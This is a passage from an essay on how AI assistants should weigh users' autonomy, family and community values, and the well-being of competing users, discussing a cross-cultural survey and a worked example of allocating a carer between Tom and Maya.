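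This supports the objection only in part. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the middle of the scale, and cultural group explained 5% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 17% of the variation in ratings of connection. People can also want a connection with an AI system and still want to choose their own goals, just as they can be close to a friend without letting the friend run their lives. The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for defenders of user choice. About half the Chinese respondents would let the AI set the terms, and a design that requires every user to be in charge would not suit them.

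The samples are small, and the Chinese one was younger and 70% male, although the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. They also note that people's answers about an imagined system may not predict how they treat a real one. 116 answers are too few to justify designing assistants for a billion people, but the study gives reason to doubt that everyone wants the same degree of control.

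### Handing the choice to a community

Defenders of user choice can reply that users can choose to let others decide. Priya could tell her assistant to give her parents' views great weight, and a Catholic could ask for advice that follows Church teaching. Neither would have to invent a personal theory of the good life. By Deci and Ryan's definition, both act autonomously as long as they endorse the arrangement.

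The reply works for most practical purposes, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Priya may think that she owes her parents a hearing whether or not she has chosen to give them one. An assistant that treats this duty as a setting she can switch off already assumes that the duty depends on her choice. Most users also never change their settings, so whoever picks the defaults will decide for them.

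Letting communities set the weights for all their members would respect Priya's view better, but it would create a problem for members who disagree. Suppose a religious community and a developer agree on an assistant that gives most weight to family harmony. Most members are happy with it, but when Priya's cousin wants to study in another city against her parents' wishes, the assistant keeps suggesting that she wait. The community's average score may rise even as her life gets worse. If older men did most of the negotiating, the weights may never have reflected what the young women wanted.

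Ruan and colleagues' rule against unacceptable losses for any group would help if someone measures young women separately. A right to leave would help more, but it would have to be private, because a cousin whose parents can see her settings isn't free to change them. Someone who rejects individual choice as a cultural imposition will also reject this right, since it again puts the individual first. But a member who can't escape the community's guidance may lose the life she wanted, which is worse than a member who wants that guidance having to ask for it once. That seems a good enough reason to let communities offer weights and to let individuals refuse them.

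### When one person's weights affect another

User-set weights work best for decisions that affect only the user. When help is scarce, it also matters how much weight each person gets, and users can't set that themselves because each would have a reason to give herself extra weight. Benjamin and colleagues' surveys provide weights for combining the parts of one person's well-being, but not for combining the well-being of different people.

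Letting people choose even just the weight of each measure can change who gets help. With equal weights on the three constructs, the carer goes to Tom, whose double-counted gain of 0.4 beats Maya's 0.33. If Maya can set her own weights and puts all the weight on feelings, her gain becomes 2 and the carer goes to her. She may be sincere, or she may have worked out what the assistant rewards. Tom could then change his weights too, and the carer would go to whoever was better at describing their needs in the assistant's terms. A developer who wants to prevent this has to use the same weights for everyone competing for the same help, and so has to choose whose weights to use.
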